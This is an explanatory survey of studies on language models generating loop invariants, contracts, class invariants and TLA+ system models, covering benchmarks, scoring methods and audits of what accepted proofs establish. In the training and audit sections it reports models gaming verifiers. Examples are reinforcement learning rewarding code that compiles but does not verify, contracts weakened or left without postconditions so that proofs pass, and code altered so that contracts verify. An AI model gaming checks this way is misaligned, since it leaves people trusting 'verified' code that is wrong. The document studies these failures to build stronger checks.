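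In their method, the model proposes an invariant, and the solver Z3 looks for values of the variables that break one of the three conditions of Hoare's rule. If Z3 finds such values, the model receives them and tries again, up to five times. The model o1 never needed a second attempt, and o1-mini needed one for five programs. The model o3-mini solved 95 programs on the first attempt and the rest within four.

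One example from Bharti and colleagues shows how the repair works but also gives reason for some caution. The model first proposed sn = i − 1. Z3 returned a state in which i is 0, size is −2 and sn is −1. The loop has ended in this state, but sn is not 0 as the goal requires. The model then added the condition 1 ≤ i ≤ size + 1, and Bharti and colleagues report that Z3 accepted the result. But the strengthened invariant implies only that sn equals size when the loop ends. If size is 5, sn is 5, not 0, so the published account must contain a mistake in either the goal or the invariant. One mistake in an example doesn't overturn a score of 133, but an independent rerun of the experiment would be worthwhile.

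### Repairing a wrong invariant

A model's first guess at an invariant matters less if the model can use a verifier's feedback to fix it. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) tested guessing and fixing separately on 210 small loops written as logical formulas. A loop counted as solved if any of 50 proposals worked. GPT-4o solved 40 percent with a plain prompt and 49 percent with instructions on how to find an invariant. With two solved examples of similar loops instead, it solved 76 percent. With both the instructions and the examples, it solved 78 percent, but that figure excludes more than half of the prompts because they were too long for the model.

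The jump from 40 to 76 percent may be largely due to how similar the examples were to the test problems. In one pair that Akhond and colleagues print, the example and the test problem have the same loop and starting values. The example's goal is to prove that x equals 0 at the end, and the test problem's goal is only to prove that x does not equal 1. Any invariant that solves the example therefore also solves the test problem, and GPT-4o could have copied it.

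Splitting the problem into parts made the results worse. Akhond and colleagues asked for separate conditions that were true at the start, preserved by each pass, or sufficient at the end, and then asked the model to combine them. GPT-4o found a condition that was true at the start for 45 percent of the loops and one that was sufficient at the end for 40 percent, but one that was preserved by each pass for only 15 percent. The combined invariants solved at most 8 percent. A condition that is preserved in isolation may have little to do with the goal, and joining it to other conditions does not necessarily give an invariant that meets all three requirements.

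GPT-4o was also poor at repairing wrong invariants. Akhond and colleagues gave it 420 of its own, two for each loop. It fixed 6 percent when given an error message that named the failed condition, and 16 percent when also given the values that broke the condition. Some of the successful repairs only removed a stray word, such as "code", that had made the formula unreadable to the solver.

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models need a different kind of feedback. Its tool, LORIS, looks for the mistake in the model's reasoning as well as in its answer. One program in the paper starts a at 0 and a counter j at 1, then loops while j ≤ m. Each of the m passes either adds 1 to a or subtracts 1. The goal is to prove that a ends between −m and m.

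GPT-4o proposed that a always lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, that j is at least 1, and that m is positive. These invariants are true, but they don't imply that j stops at m + 1, so the proof fails. When Li and colleagues told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced its condition on a with the goal itself, −m ≤ a ≤ m. That condition isn't inductive, because a could equal m with a pass still to come.

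LORIS handles the same failure in four steps:

1. It asks the model to write out a proof of the condition that failed.
2. A separate session with a model translates each step of the proof into a logical implication.
3. Z3 checks each implication. Here it rejects "j > m, therefore j = m + 1", because j could be larger.
4. The model sees which step was wrong and why, and proposes a new invariant. In this case it added j ≤ m + 1, and the proof succeeded.

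The translation in step 2 is not always accurate. Li and colleagues read 108 translated steps and found 90 correct. A bad translation can mislead the model for a round, but it can't get a wrong invariant accepted, because Frama-C checks the final answer separately.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five runs, and 93.1 percent of all runs succeeded. Two earlier systems that mostly show the model counterexamples, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, solved 414 and 409 with the same model. For 140 of LORIS's 445 programs, the model's first attempt failed in every run, so they required feedback. These results are not directly comparable with the low repair rates found by Akhond and colleagues, who counted how many individual wrong invariants GPT-4o could fix. Li and colleagues counted programs solved within ten minutes, with as many rounds of feedback as the limits allowed.

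Some of the remaining failures are relevant to whether models can maintain an invariant. In one program, a variable called flag decides which of two patterns the loop follows. If flag is set, k stays at 0, and otherwise j stays equal to 2k + 2. The model proposed that one pattern or the other always holds, which is true but not inductive, because the invariant must also specify which pattern goes with which value of flag. After the feedback, the model weakened the condition to a statement about remainders after division by 4, or deleted it, instead of adding flag. The verifier detected this because the benchmark had fixed the goal, and the weaker condition could not prove it.

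### Why the scores differ

The studies differ in their programs, their models and what they count as success.

| Study | Programs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 866 C programs, some with several loops | 710 verified invariants from GPT-5.2, with one proposal per program |
| Bharti and colleagues | 133 C programs with one loop each | all 133 solved, within four proposals |
| Akhond and colleagues | 210 small loops written as formulas | up to 78 percent solved by GPT-4o, with 50 proposals per loop |
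| Li and colleagues | 460 C programs with one loop each | 445 solved with GPT-4.1, in at least one of five runs |

Program size probably matters most. Programs in the harder half of *INVBENCH*, Wei and colleagues' first benchmark, averaged 62 lines. The sets used for earlier systems averaged 22 lines for LaM4Inv, 23 for LEMUR and 27 for Loopy, which filters and repairs invariants proposed by a model. The longer programs also contained several loops, functions, arrays and pointers, which the older sets mostly lack. Loopy solved 403 of the 469 programs in its own set, but only 50 of the 113 in the harder half of *INVBENCH*. LaM4Inv solved 299 of 316 in its own set and none of the 113. LaM4Inv may have dropped partly because it seems to need some preparation of the input that its documentation doesn't describe.

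Even the longer programs are much smaller than commercial software. Success on Code2Inv shows that a model can find the invariant of a short loop that uses a few whole numbers. Finding one for the account program's loop over a list of deposits would be about as hard, but doing the same for a bank's whole payment system would be much harder.

Some older benchmarks may also be contaminated, meaning that the test problems or their answers appeared in a model's training data. The Code2Inv programs have been public since 2018, so o1 may have recognised some of them. Contamination probably doesn't explain all of o1's improvement, because GPT-4 could also have been trained on these programs and solved only 107 with LEMUR, after 4.7 proposals on average. Better reasoning probably accounts for much of the improvement. A cleaner test would use new programs, or change the constants and structure of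 the old ones enough that memorised answers fail.

The choice of solver can change a score as much as the choice of model. Many papers on LLM-based verifiers don't compare them with UAutomizer, a conventional tool that uses no language model. When Wei and colleagues ran UAutomizer on LaM4Inv's own 316 programs, it solved 299 in ten seconds. LaM4Inv solved 144 in ten seconds and needed ten minutes to reach 299. On Loopy's own set, UAutomizer solved 413 programs and Loopy solved 403. Bharti and colleagues compared their system with ESBMC but not with UAutomizer on its own, so their results don't show how much a model adds to the best conventional tool.

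The number of a model's invariants that count as verified also depends on the solver. GPT-5.2 had 710 verified with UAutomizer but only 455 when Wei and colleagues used ESBMC. ESBMC is the weaker solver, so the invariants could help it more. With GPT-5.2's invariants, it solved 30 extra programs at 60 seconds, compared with 21 for UAutomizer. At 500 seconds, each solver gained only one.

Time limits also affect the results. *INVBENCH* gave each check only as much time as UAutomizer had needed for the whole problem. Under that limit, OpenAI's o3 did best on the easier programs. It produced verified invariants for 39.8 percent of them, and the average speedup across all the easier programs was 9 percent. GPT-5.2's much higher share in the revised study reflects a newer model, a different set of programs and probably longer time limits.

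GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, is also the newest frontier model in any of these experiments. The leading models of late 2026 would probably find more invariants, so the scores probably understate what models can do. The same problems with selection and baselines would affect tests of newer models.

### Training models to write invariants

Training experiments test whether a model can learn to find invariants. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o write new C programs with loops and assertions, ran UAutomizer on them, and kept 3,589 that UAutomizer could prove correct. They then fine-tuned models on these programs and the invariants in UAutomizer's proofs. On the easier half of *INVBENCH*, Qwen3-Coder-480B found a correct invariant for 40.7 percent of programs after fine-tuning, up from 14.2 percent. On the harder half, the fine-tuned models did no better than before. In the revised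 study, fine-tuning raised one model's total of verified invariants only from 419 to 431.

Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, blame the training data. UAutomizer's invariants are true, but they can be very hard to read. One printed in the paper is 3,084 characters long and joins 75 conditions. In a smaller example, a program starts with x = 0 and y = 100, and each pass adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y until y is zero or less. The goal is to prove that x > y at the end. UAutomizer produced a list of 21 cases, such as "x is at least 48 and y is at least 16". A person would notice that 5x + 3y is always 300, because each pass adds 15 to the sum and takes 15 away. When the loop ends, y is at most 0, so x is at least 60 and therefore greater than y.

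A model trained on the list of cases may learn the solver's habits instead of the logic of the loop. Pinto and colleagues therefore built a pipeline, called WONDA, that cleans the data before training:

1. A program removes clutter, such as conditions of the form n ≤ n and unnecessary parentheses.
2. A language model, Kimi K2 Thinking, proposes up to four shorter versions of each long invariant. For example, it may replace a list of values with a range, or a list of cases with an equation.
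3. UAutomizer checks every new version. The pipeline keeps those that are correct and sufficient to prove the goal, and grades higher the ones that also make verification faster.

The model in step 2 may change an invariant's meaning, but step 3 ensures that the 7,284 remaining training examples are still valid.

Pinto and colleagues tested small models on 123 hard cases from Wei and colleagues' benchmark. Before training, Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, found correct invariants for 22.8 percent of them. This rose to 29.3 percent after training on UAutomizer's raw output, 33.1 percent after training on output from the first cleaning step, and 44.4 percent after training on output from the full pipeline. Llama-3.1-8B went from 14.9 to 45.5 percent. On easier cases, training on the raw invariants lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 42.3 to 26.9 percent, partly because the model began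 to write conditions with invalid syntax. Training on the curated invariants instead raised it to 50.8 percent.

Pinto and colleagues also report that a trained model with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5.2, but it did so only in average verification time, which fell from 193 seconds for UAutomizer alone to about 163 seconds with either model. GPT-5.2 scored 72.4 percent on correctness and the smaller model 43.4 percent. The smaller model could still match GPT-5.2 on time because the solver also works on the original problem in parallel, so a failed proposal adds no time, and a few very large speedups can make up for many failures. GPT-5.2's response time also added about eight seconds per problem on average.

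UAutomizer alone had timed out on the 20 hardest of the 123 cases, and no model, trained or not, solved more than four of these in a run. The training data may be one reason, because it contains only programs that UAutomizer could already prove. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit UAutomizer's limits, and suggest adding examples from other verifiers.

King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, tried to teach models to repair invariants as well as guess them. They started from Dafny programs with correct invariants and damaged the invariants with 26 kinds of edit. One kind changes 0 ≤ i ≤ n to 0 ≤ i < n, a mistake that Dafny's introductory guide warns about. Others delete a condition, narrow the range of a "for every" statement, or use a condition from a different loop. Whenever Dafny rejected the damaged version, they stored it with the error message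 and the correct invariant as a training example. One verified program can yield many such examples.

Training raised the share of programs verified from 8.1 to 50.8 percent for Gemma-4-E4B and from 9.3 to 53.6 percent for Qwen3.5-4B, in a test on 472 programs from DafnyBench, a collection of verified Dafny code. The untrained Gemma model reached only 26.7 percent when allowed to reason at length before answering. Invariants with several errors made better training material than those with a single error. The repair examples helped most when the model could try again after an error message, which supports Li and colleagues' view that models can use feedback if it comes in a form they can interpret.

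Models this small can run on an ordinary computer, so a company would not have to send its code to an outside provider. King and Koutavas add that a local model can't be withdrawn. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its programming interface in 2026, so nobody can now repeat the early experiments that used it.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without correct answers, by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepts its output. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model was trained this way with Dafny as the verifier. Its reward kept rising on the training problems while its results on other problems lagged. Part of the reward was for code that compiled but did not verify, so a higher reward did not always mean more proofs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) raises the broader concern that a model can learn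 to pass the verifier without writing correct code. King and Koutavas, who don't use reinforcement learning, rule out one way of doing this, weakening the contract. Their program accepts only invariants for the loops under repair, inserts them into the original code, and ignores any other change.

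## Benchmarks on contracts, class invariants and system models

In the loop experiments, the benchmark specified the property to prove, so the proof failed if the invariant was too weak. A model that writes a whole contract must also specify what the function should guarantee, and a verifier will accept a contract that guarantees almost nothing. Researchers therefore grade contracts by comparing the behavior they permit with that of a correct program.

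### How researchers grade a specification

A specification is sound if it accepts all correct behaviour and complete if it rejects all wrong behaviour. Benchmarks usually define correct behaviour with a reference contract that experts have written or reviewed. Suppose P is the reference precondition, Q is the reference postcondition, and R is the postcondition that a model proposes. For every input x and output y:

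- R is sound if P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ R(x, y).
- R is complete if P(x) ∧ R(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y).

These implications can be hard to prove, so researchers often test them on examples. In the accounts program, A holds 100 and B holds 50. A transfer of 30 should leave 70 and 80, and a transfer of 0 should leave 100 and 50. A sound postcondition accepts both outcomes. A complete postcondition rejects wrong outcomes for the transfer of 30, such as 100 and 50 (no money moves), 130 and 20 (the money moves the wrong way), and 70 and 50 (the money disappears).

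| Proposed postcondition | Correct outcomes accepted | Wrong outcomes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| anything is allowed | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| the total is unchanged and no balance is negative | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| the total is unchanged and A goes down | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| A goes down and B goes up by exactly the amount | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The postcondition "the total is unchanged and A goes down" is unsound because it rejects a correct transfer of 0. It is also incomplete, even though it rejects every wrong outcome in the test, because it would accept balances of 71 and 79 if the function moved 29 instead of 30. A completeness score therefore depends on which wrong outcomes the testers include.

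Preconditions can also be too strict or too loose. If A's balance is 100, "the amount is less than A's balance" excludes a valid transfer of all 100, while "the amount is at least zero" allows a transfer of 120.

Testers can produce wrong outcomes by altering a correct output, such as by adding 1 to it. They can also mutate the program, such as by changing a minus to a plus, and record what it returns. Or they can give the mutated program and the contract to a verifier. If the mutated program still passes, the contract doesn't distinguish it from the original.

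### Scoring code, specification and proof separately

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, tested models on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. For each task, a model had to write the code, the specification, or a proof that the reference code meets the reference specification. To grade a specification, Ye and colleagues had language models try to prove the two implications, and fell back on tests when that failed. (They use "sound" and "complete" the other way round from the definitions above.)

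OpenAI's o3 was the best general-purpose model in the study. On its first attempt it wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of the tasks, a sound and complete specification for 52.3 percent, and a valid proof for 4.9 percent. Postconditions were generally harder than preconditions. Goedel Prover V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, wrote valid proofs for 11.2 percent of the tasks, and the best proof result after 64 rounds of error messages was 20.1 percent.

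The hardest test required code, specification and proof together, and no model passed it on more than 3.2 percent of tasks. Ye and colleagues required the proof to use the reference specification instead of the model's own. Otherwise a model could write a specification that repeats its code, which would be trivial to prove and no simpler for a reviewer to read than the code itself.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,006 harder problems from the programming-competition sites LeetCode and Codeforces, with solutions in Rust and proofs for the verifier Verus. The median reference specification is 26 lines long, and the median proof is 94. GPT-5.5 did best overall on the first attempt. It wrote correct code for 97.5 percent of the problems, a correct specification for 57.2 percent and a valid proof for 13.8 percent, and did all three for 6.8 percent. Other models wrote fewer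 correct specifications. Claude Opus 4.7 got 27.2 percent right, and Qwen 3.6 got only 0.4 percent right, although it wrote correct code for 82.5 percent of the problems.

To grade postconditions, Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe, a tool that turns a Verus postcondition into a Rust program that checks whether a given input and output satisfy it. The benchmark has a median of 2,610 wrong outputs per problem for these programs to check. Post2Exe could convert 85 percent of the benchmark's own postconditions. People review the ones it can't convert, such as those with a "for every" statement that ranges over infinitely many values.

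Post2Exe also found 60 incomplete postconditions among the reference specifications, which experts had written or reviewed. One was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted the positions −9 and −8. About 6 percent of the benchmark had gaps like this, so careful reading by experts does not ensure that a contract is complete. A later audit of accepted proofs also uses Post2Exe.

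Adding the reference specification to the English description improved models' code in VERINA, but in VeriContest it lowered GPT-5.5's score from 97.5 to 84.5 percent. With the specification alone, the model scored 77.4 percent. Models often copied number types that exist only in Verus's logic into the executable code, which then did not compile. Some of the drop therefore comes from compile errors, which an agent that can run the compiler would probably fix. Still, anyone who wants to regenerate code from specifications, as Chlipala proposes, would do well to keep the English description too.

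### Proof is no longer the bottleneck

VeriContest's proof scores went out of date within five months. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the code and specifications of all 1,007 problems then in the benchmark into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, and Lean's kernel checked every proof. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

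The model worked as an agent that could run Lean any number of times before submitting a proof. Lean accepted 71 percent of the proofs at the first official check, and no proof needed more than seven checks. The agent could not change the code or the theorem, and the checks rejected any proof that relied on extra axioms.

One problem is to reverse the digits of a number. The program repeatedly removes the last digit of the original number and appends it to the result. For 123, the two numbers start as 123 and 0, then become 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. The agent's loop invariant was that neither number is negative and that finishing the reversal from the current pair gives the right answer. The agent had not seen the benchmark's own proof, which uses essentially the same invariant.

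Most of the improvement seems to come from using a newer model with feedback rather than from the switch to Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. GPT-5.5 had solved 48.5 percent of a more representative set of 200 problems after ten rounds of repair. Claude may have seen some of the Verus proofs in training, because they had been public since May 2026, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

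Smaller models can also prove many of these theorems. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest reasoning setting, proved all 50 theorems that had taken Opus longest. In a second run of the whole benchmark, the cheap model GPT-6 Luna proved 1,146 theorems and Opus proved the other 179, for a recorded cost of $643 instead of $1,792.

In all these runs, the benchmark supplied the specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues, who make the verifier they tested, say they do not yet know how well the results carry over to their customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

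### Contracts that pass but say little

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) required models to write contracts for Java methods from the code alone, with descriptive names removed. Unlike a contract written from an English description, one derived from code can describe only what the code does, so if a transfer function charges a fee by mistake, the contract may guarantee the fee.

Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 contracts that the Java verifier OpenJML had accepted. Most came from six language models, ranging from CodeLlama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the rest from two older tools. Of these contracts, 22.7 percent had no postcondition, and 5.6 percent came with code that the model had changed.

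One accepted contract was for a method that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. Its postcondition guaranteed only that a lower-case letter becomes some capital letter, so it allowed "a" to become "Q". Its precondition excluded "+", which the method handles correctly. The contract needed a stronger postcondition and a weaker precondition, but the verifier reported no problem.

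Spec-Harness finds such faults by replacing the method's body with a fixed input and output. It then uses the verifier to try to prove that the contract accepts the pair or that it rejects it, and ignores cases where neither proof succeeds. This gives separate scores for the soundness and completeness of the precondition and the postcondition, so someone writing a contract can tell which condition to change and whether to strengthen or weaken it.

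Only 35.6 percent of the accepted contracts met the standard, which was to accept at least three quarters of the correct outputs and reject at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Houdini, a tool from before language models, did worst relative to its verification rate. OpenJML accepted Houdini's contracts for 94.2 percent of the methods in one benchmark, but only 2 percent met the standard. In 90.7 percent of Houdini's accepted contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so the postcondition never had to hold.

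These figures are estimates because the standard depends on a few tests for each method. Two doctoral students judged 100 of the contracts, and their verdicts matched the standard for 67. Most of the disagreements involved contracts whose preconditions exclude valid inputs, a flaw the standard does not measure separately.

### Rewarding stronger contracts

If weak contracts pass because only the verifier checks them, an obvious remedy is to score their strength while the model is writing them. Misu and colleagues gave coding agents access to Spec-Harness and graded the results on tests the agents had not seen. For Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of tasks with a verified contract that met the standard rose from 60 to 75 percent on one benchmark and from 25 to 41 percent on a harder one.

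Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less, from 52 to 62 percent and from 23 to 28 percent. It also produced fewer contracts that passed the verifier, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove and each agent could make only ten tool calls per task. Scoring an agent only by how many contracts verify would therefore reward weaker contracts.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSyn*, use mutated programs to strengthen contracts for C code. The method splits a program into parts and starts with those that other parts depend on. For each part:

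1. The model writes contracts and loop invariants, and Frama-C returns the ones it cannot prove for repair.
2. A program makes mutated versions of the code and discards those that compile to the same machine code as the original.
3. Frama-C checks the contracts and invariants against each mutated version.
4. If they pass on more than a quarter of the versions, the model sees one of these and must add a condition that tells it apart from the original. This can happen up to five times.

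Ma and colleagues tested SpecSyn on 50 files averaging 456 lines, much longer than the programs in most earlier benchmarks. With GPT-5, 96.7 percent of SpecSyn's conditions were correct, and they covered 75.9 percent of the conditions in human-written reference specifications. Without the mutation step, coverage fell to 63.3 percent. Codex, with the same model and access to Frama-C, covered 68.1 percent.

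In a second experiment, the programs came with 1,421 assertions to prove. SpecSyn's contracts and invariants were strong enough to prove 1,022 of them, compared with 883 for Codex. This experiment is closer to the loop benchmarks because the assertions were fixed in advance, but the model still had to work out what each function must guarantee to the others.

Mutation scores can overstate how strong a contract is. Misu and colleagues examined an earlier score that counts every failed verification as a detected fault. In their sample, only 27 percent of these detections came from a postcondition that rejected the faulty program, and 32 percent were timeouts. SpecSyn's internal score also counts any failure to prove a condition as a detection, so it may have the same weakness. The 1,022 proofs do not depend on that score.

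Training can also favor stronger contracts. SAFE, a system that trains models to write proofs for Rust code, uses tests to filter weak specifications out of its training data. Re:Form, a 2025 project on Dafny, uses reinforcement learning and gives the model a higher reward if the verifier can show that its contract is at least as strong as a reference contract, meaning it admits at least the same inputs and permits no additional outputs. A contract that guarantees nothing fails this comparison, so the model gains little by making its contracts easy to prove. However, someone has to supply a reference contract for each training problem.

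### Class invariants

A class invariant covers every operation in a class, while a contract covers only one. A model that reads only the deposit operation of the account class might propose that the balance equals the total of the deposits, a condition that deposits preserve but withdrawals break. The model has to consider both operations together to find that the balance equals deposits minus withdrawals.

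ClassInvGen, a 2025 system by Sun and colleagues, uses a language model to write candidate invariants for C++ classes as executable checks, along with tests that use the classes. It then runs the tests to filter out false candidates. For a bank account class, a test that deposits 100 and withdraws 30 would eliminate "the balance equals total deposits", because the balance would be 70. The tests need to combine operations in many ways, because a test that only makes deposits would not eliminate this candidate.

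A trivial invariant passes every test, so Sun and colleagues also introduce bugs into the classes and measure how many the invariants detect. For example, if a faulty withdrawal is recorded in the list but not subtracted from the balance, the correct invariant becomes false immediately. On standard C++ data structures, ClassInvGen did better than both Daikon and a language model without the tests. Sun and colleagues also applied it to several classes in a widely used C++ program. ClassInvGen's invariants have passed tests but have not been proved, so they could still fail on a sequence of operations that the tests did not cover.

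### Models of distributed systems

TLA+ is a language for describing systems in which several processes run at once. A TLA+ model lists the system's variables, their starting values and the actions that can change them. The model checker TLC searches for a state that breaks an invariant. If the TLA+ model does not match the code, TLC may miss real bugs or report bugs that do not exist.

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, had language models write TLA+ models of eleven real systems. They range from a 175-line distributed queue to the 5,360 lines with which servers running ZooKeeper, a coordination service, elect a leader. The benchmark gives four scores:

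- Syntax: does the TLA+ model follow the rules of the language?
- Runtime: how many of its actions can TLC execute without an error?
- Conformance: does it allow the steps that the real system took in recorded runs?
- Invariants: does it satisfy conditions such as "at most one thread holds the lock"?

SysMoBench supplies the invariants itself, so it provides little evidence about whether language models can choose good ones. It does not show the invariants to the model. A review on emptysqua.re, a blog whose author writes TLA+, describes hiding the invariants as a blind test of whether the model understood the system.

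In the 2025 results, all four language models did well on a 213-line lock from an operating system. Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, was much harder, and only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a TLA+ model of it that reached the last two tests. Its statement-by-statement translation of the code satisfied 92.3 percent of the invariants but scored only 15.4 percent on conformance, which shows that a TLA+ model can satisfy almost every invariant and still not match the system.

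Across the benchmark, the TLA+ models violated 8.3 percent of the safety properties and 41.9 percent of the liveness properties. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the language models had trouble reasoning about what must eventually happen.

The benchmark's team reran it on newer models in 2026, and SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+* gives the results. The leading language models were nearly perfect on syntax but averaged about 46 percent on conformance and 41 percent on invariants. Invariant scores ranged from 16 percent for the weakest model to 81 percent for Gemini 3.1.

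The language models often described a textbook version of a protocol instead of the code they were given. In ZooKeeper, a server keeps only the latest vote from each other server. Claude Sonnet's TLA+ model also kept the old votes, so it could count two votes from the same server. Memorisation could also inflate scores on other TLA+ benchmarks. *ALIAS* (2026) notes that one benchmark draws its specifications from 13 public repositories, so a language model may have seen the answers in training.

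These scores are for language models without specialised tools. Specula, an agent the same team built to write TLA+ models, gets full marks for conformance and invariants on all the current tasks. *Specula* (2026) reports that it found 62 bugs in system code, while two simpler agents found 2 and 3. The simpler agents did not check their TLA+ models against the code, so they left out details and reported violations that could not occur in the real system.

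A perfect conformance score shows only that the TLA+ model agrees with the recorded runs, which may not cover everything the code can do. In one case described by SIGOPS, the recorded runs never included one of the operations on a lock, so the test could not check that part of the TLA+ model.

### Specification is now the weakest link

The studies that score code, specification and proof separately show how quickly the order has changed.

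| Study | Model | Code | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, first attempt | o3 | 72.6% | 52.3% | 4.9% |
| Xie and colleagues, first attempt | GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, repeated attempts | Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 100% |

Proof was the weakest of the three until the middle of 2026. On problems of this size it no longer is, and specification is probably the weakest now. In the most recent results for writing contracts, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol scored 75 and 41 percent, even with help from Spec-Harness. Some of the failures were contracts that the verifier did not accept, so these scores partly reflect failures of proof. Newer models would probably also beat GPT-5.5's 57.2 percent on VeriContest, especially with repeated attempts.

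There is reason to expect specification to lag, however. An agent with a verifier can keep trying until the verifier accepts its proof. An equally clear check on a specification requires a reference contract or tests with known correct answers. Spec-Harness gets its correct answers by running a reference program. When an agent writes new software from a short request, there is usually no such program, and the people requesting it may not have decided what should happen in every case.

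## Audits of what an accepted proof establishes

A model that writes both a program and the statement to prove can get its proof accepted by requiring very little of the program. Several studies from 2026 examined accepted proofs to find out how often this happens, and others tested ways to prevent it.

### Acceptance, reference and fidelity

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three questions that a single "verified" score runs together:

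1. Acceptance: does the verifier accept the proof?
2. Reference: does the proved statement mention the separate specification at all?
3. Fidelity: does the specification match the requirement?

Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. In the Dafny version below, the specification is a named condition, MaxCorrect, and the function guarantees that its result m satisfies it:

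```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this program. For the list 5, 3, 7, it returns 0 instead of 7, which still satisfies the guarantee because 0 is not negative. The proof refers to the specification, but the specification lacks fidelity. Dafny would also accept the program without the "ensures" line, and then even a perfect definition of MaxCorrect would make no difference, because nothing would connect it to the function.

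The weak guarantee also rules out correct code. The maximum of the list −5, −3 is −3, which is negative, so Dafny would reject a function that always finds the true maximum, although it accepts one that always returns 0. An adequate guarantee requires that m is in the list and that no number in the list is larger than m. The second requirement alone would allow 1,000 as the maximum of 5, 3, 7.

Vempaty and colleagues test for reference with a small program that looks for at least one postcondition naming a condition from the specification. The program takes less than ten milliseconds per component, but it wrongly rejects useful postconditions that are written out directly, such as "the result is twice the input", and wrongly accepts named conditions that are always true.

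### What the 1.9 percent figure means

Vempaty and colleagues applied this test to a pipeline that another team published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and translates it into Python. They reran the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, 3.4 percent had a postcondition that did not refer to the separate specification, and 1.9 percent had one that did. On two other sets of Python tasks, 2.7 percent and 2.3 percent of accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to the specification.

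The prompt is probably the main reason for this result, so these numbers do not show that about 98 percent of AI-verified code is meaningless. The example that the pipeline shows the model has no postcondition. It lists expected results as test cases, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs, and the model followed this example. Vempaty and colleagues used only one model and did not compare this prompt with one that asks for postconditions, so they cannot separate the effect of the prompt from the model's ability.

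Also, a proof can still establish something useful when the reference is missing. Some of the postconditions in the 3.4 percent may be good. Even without a postcondition, Dafny proves some useful properties, such as that the program's loops stop.

Most of the programs also worked, but the evidence for this comes from tests. Of those without a postcondition, 94.2 percent passed HumanEval's own tests. On a stricter set of tests for the same tasks, only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed, so at least 355 of the 1,625 that Dafny had accepted failed. A customer who saw only the 99.1 percent acceptance rate would not have known about these failures.

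Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, give a fairer estimate of how often models verify code against an incomplete specification, because they did ask the models for a specification. Each model read an English requirement, wrote a contract for it, and then wrote code that had to satisfy that contract. The 400 problems covered C, Java, Rust and Python. Qian and colleagues graded the contracts against a hand-written list of obligations that the model never saw.

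Across four models, the verifiers accepted 71 percent of the programs, but only about 44 percent were both accepted and had a complete contract, meaning one that covered every obligation. About 38 percent of the accepted programs therefore had incomplete contracts. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with accepted code and complete contracts for about 60 percent of the problems. C was the hardest language, partly because a C contract must also state which parts of memory a function may change. The verifier accepted 73 of Claude's 100 C programs, but only 30 of those had complete contracts.

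Qian and colleagues also found that better contracts can lower the acceptance rate. Having the models list each requirement separately before writing the contract made the contracts more complete on average for every model in every language. But for Kimi K2.7 Code in Rust, the number of accepted programs fell from 91 to 60, and the number both accepted and complete fell from 57 to 43. A team that judges its agents by acceptance alone would have dropped the more careful method in this case for the wrong reason.

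### Programs that pass every proof and fail tests

Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter pipeline. One agent writes the specification, another writes the code and a third writes the proof, all using Claude Opus 4.7. The pipeline counts a component as verified only if its proof refers to the specification. The team then ran the finished Rust programs on hidden tests.

| Tasks | Attempts | Fully verified | Fully verified but failed hidden tests |
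|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust, short basic problems | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| LeetCode problems from VeriContest | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

A test can fail even when the specification is right. The translation from Dafny to Rust may have introduced an error, the program may have run out of time or memory, or the test may have expected the wrong answer. Vempaty and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause, so the two percentages are upper limits on how often these tests exposed a bad specification.

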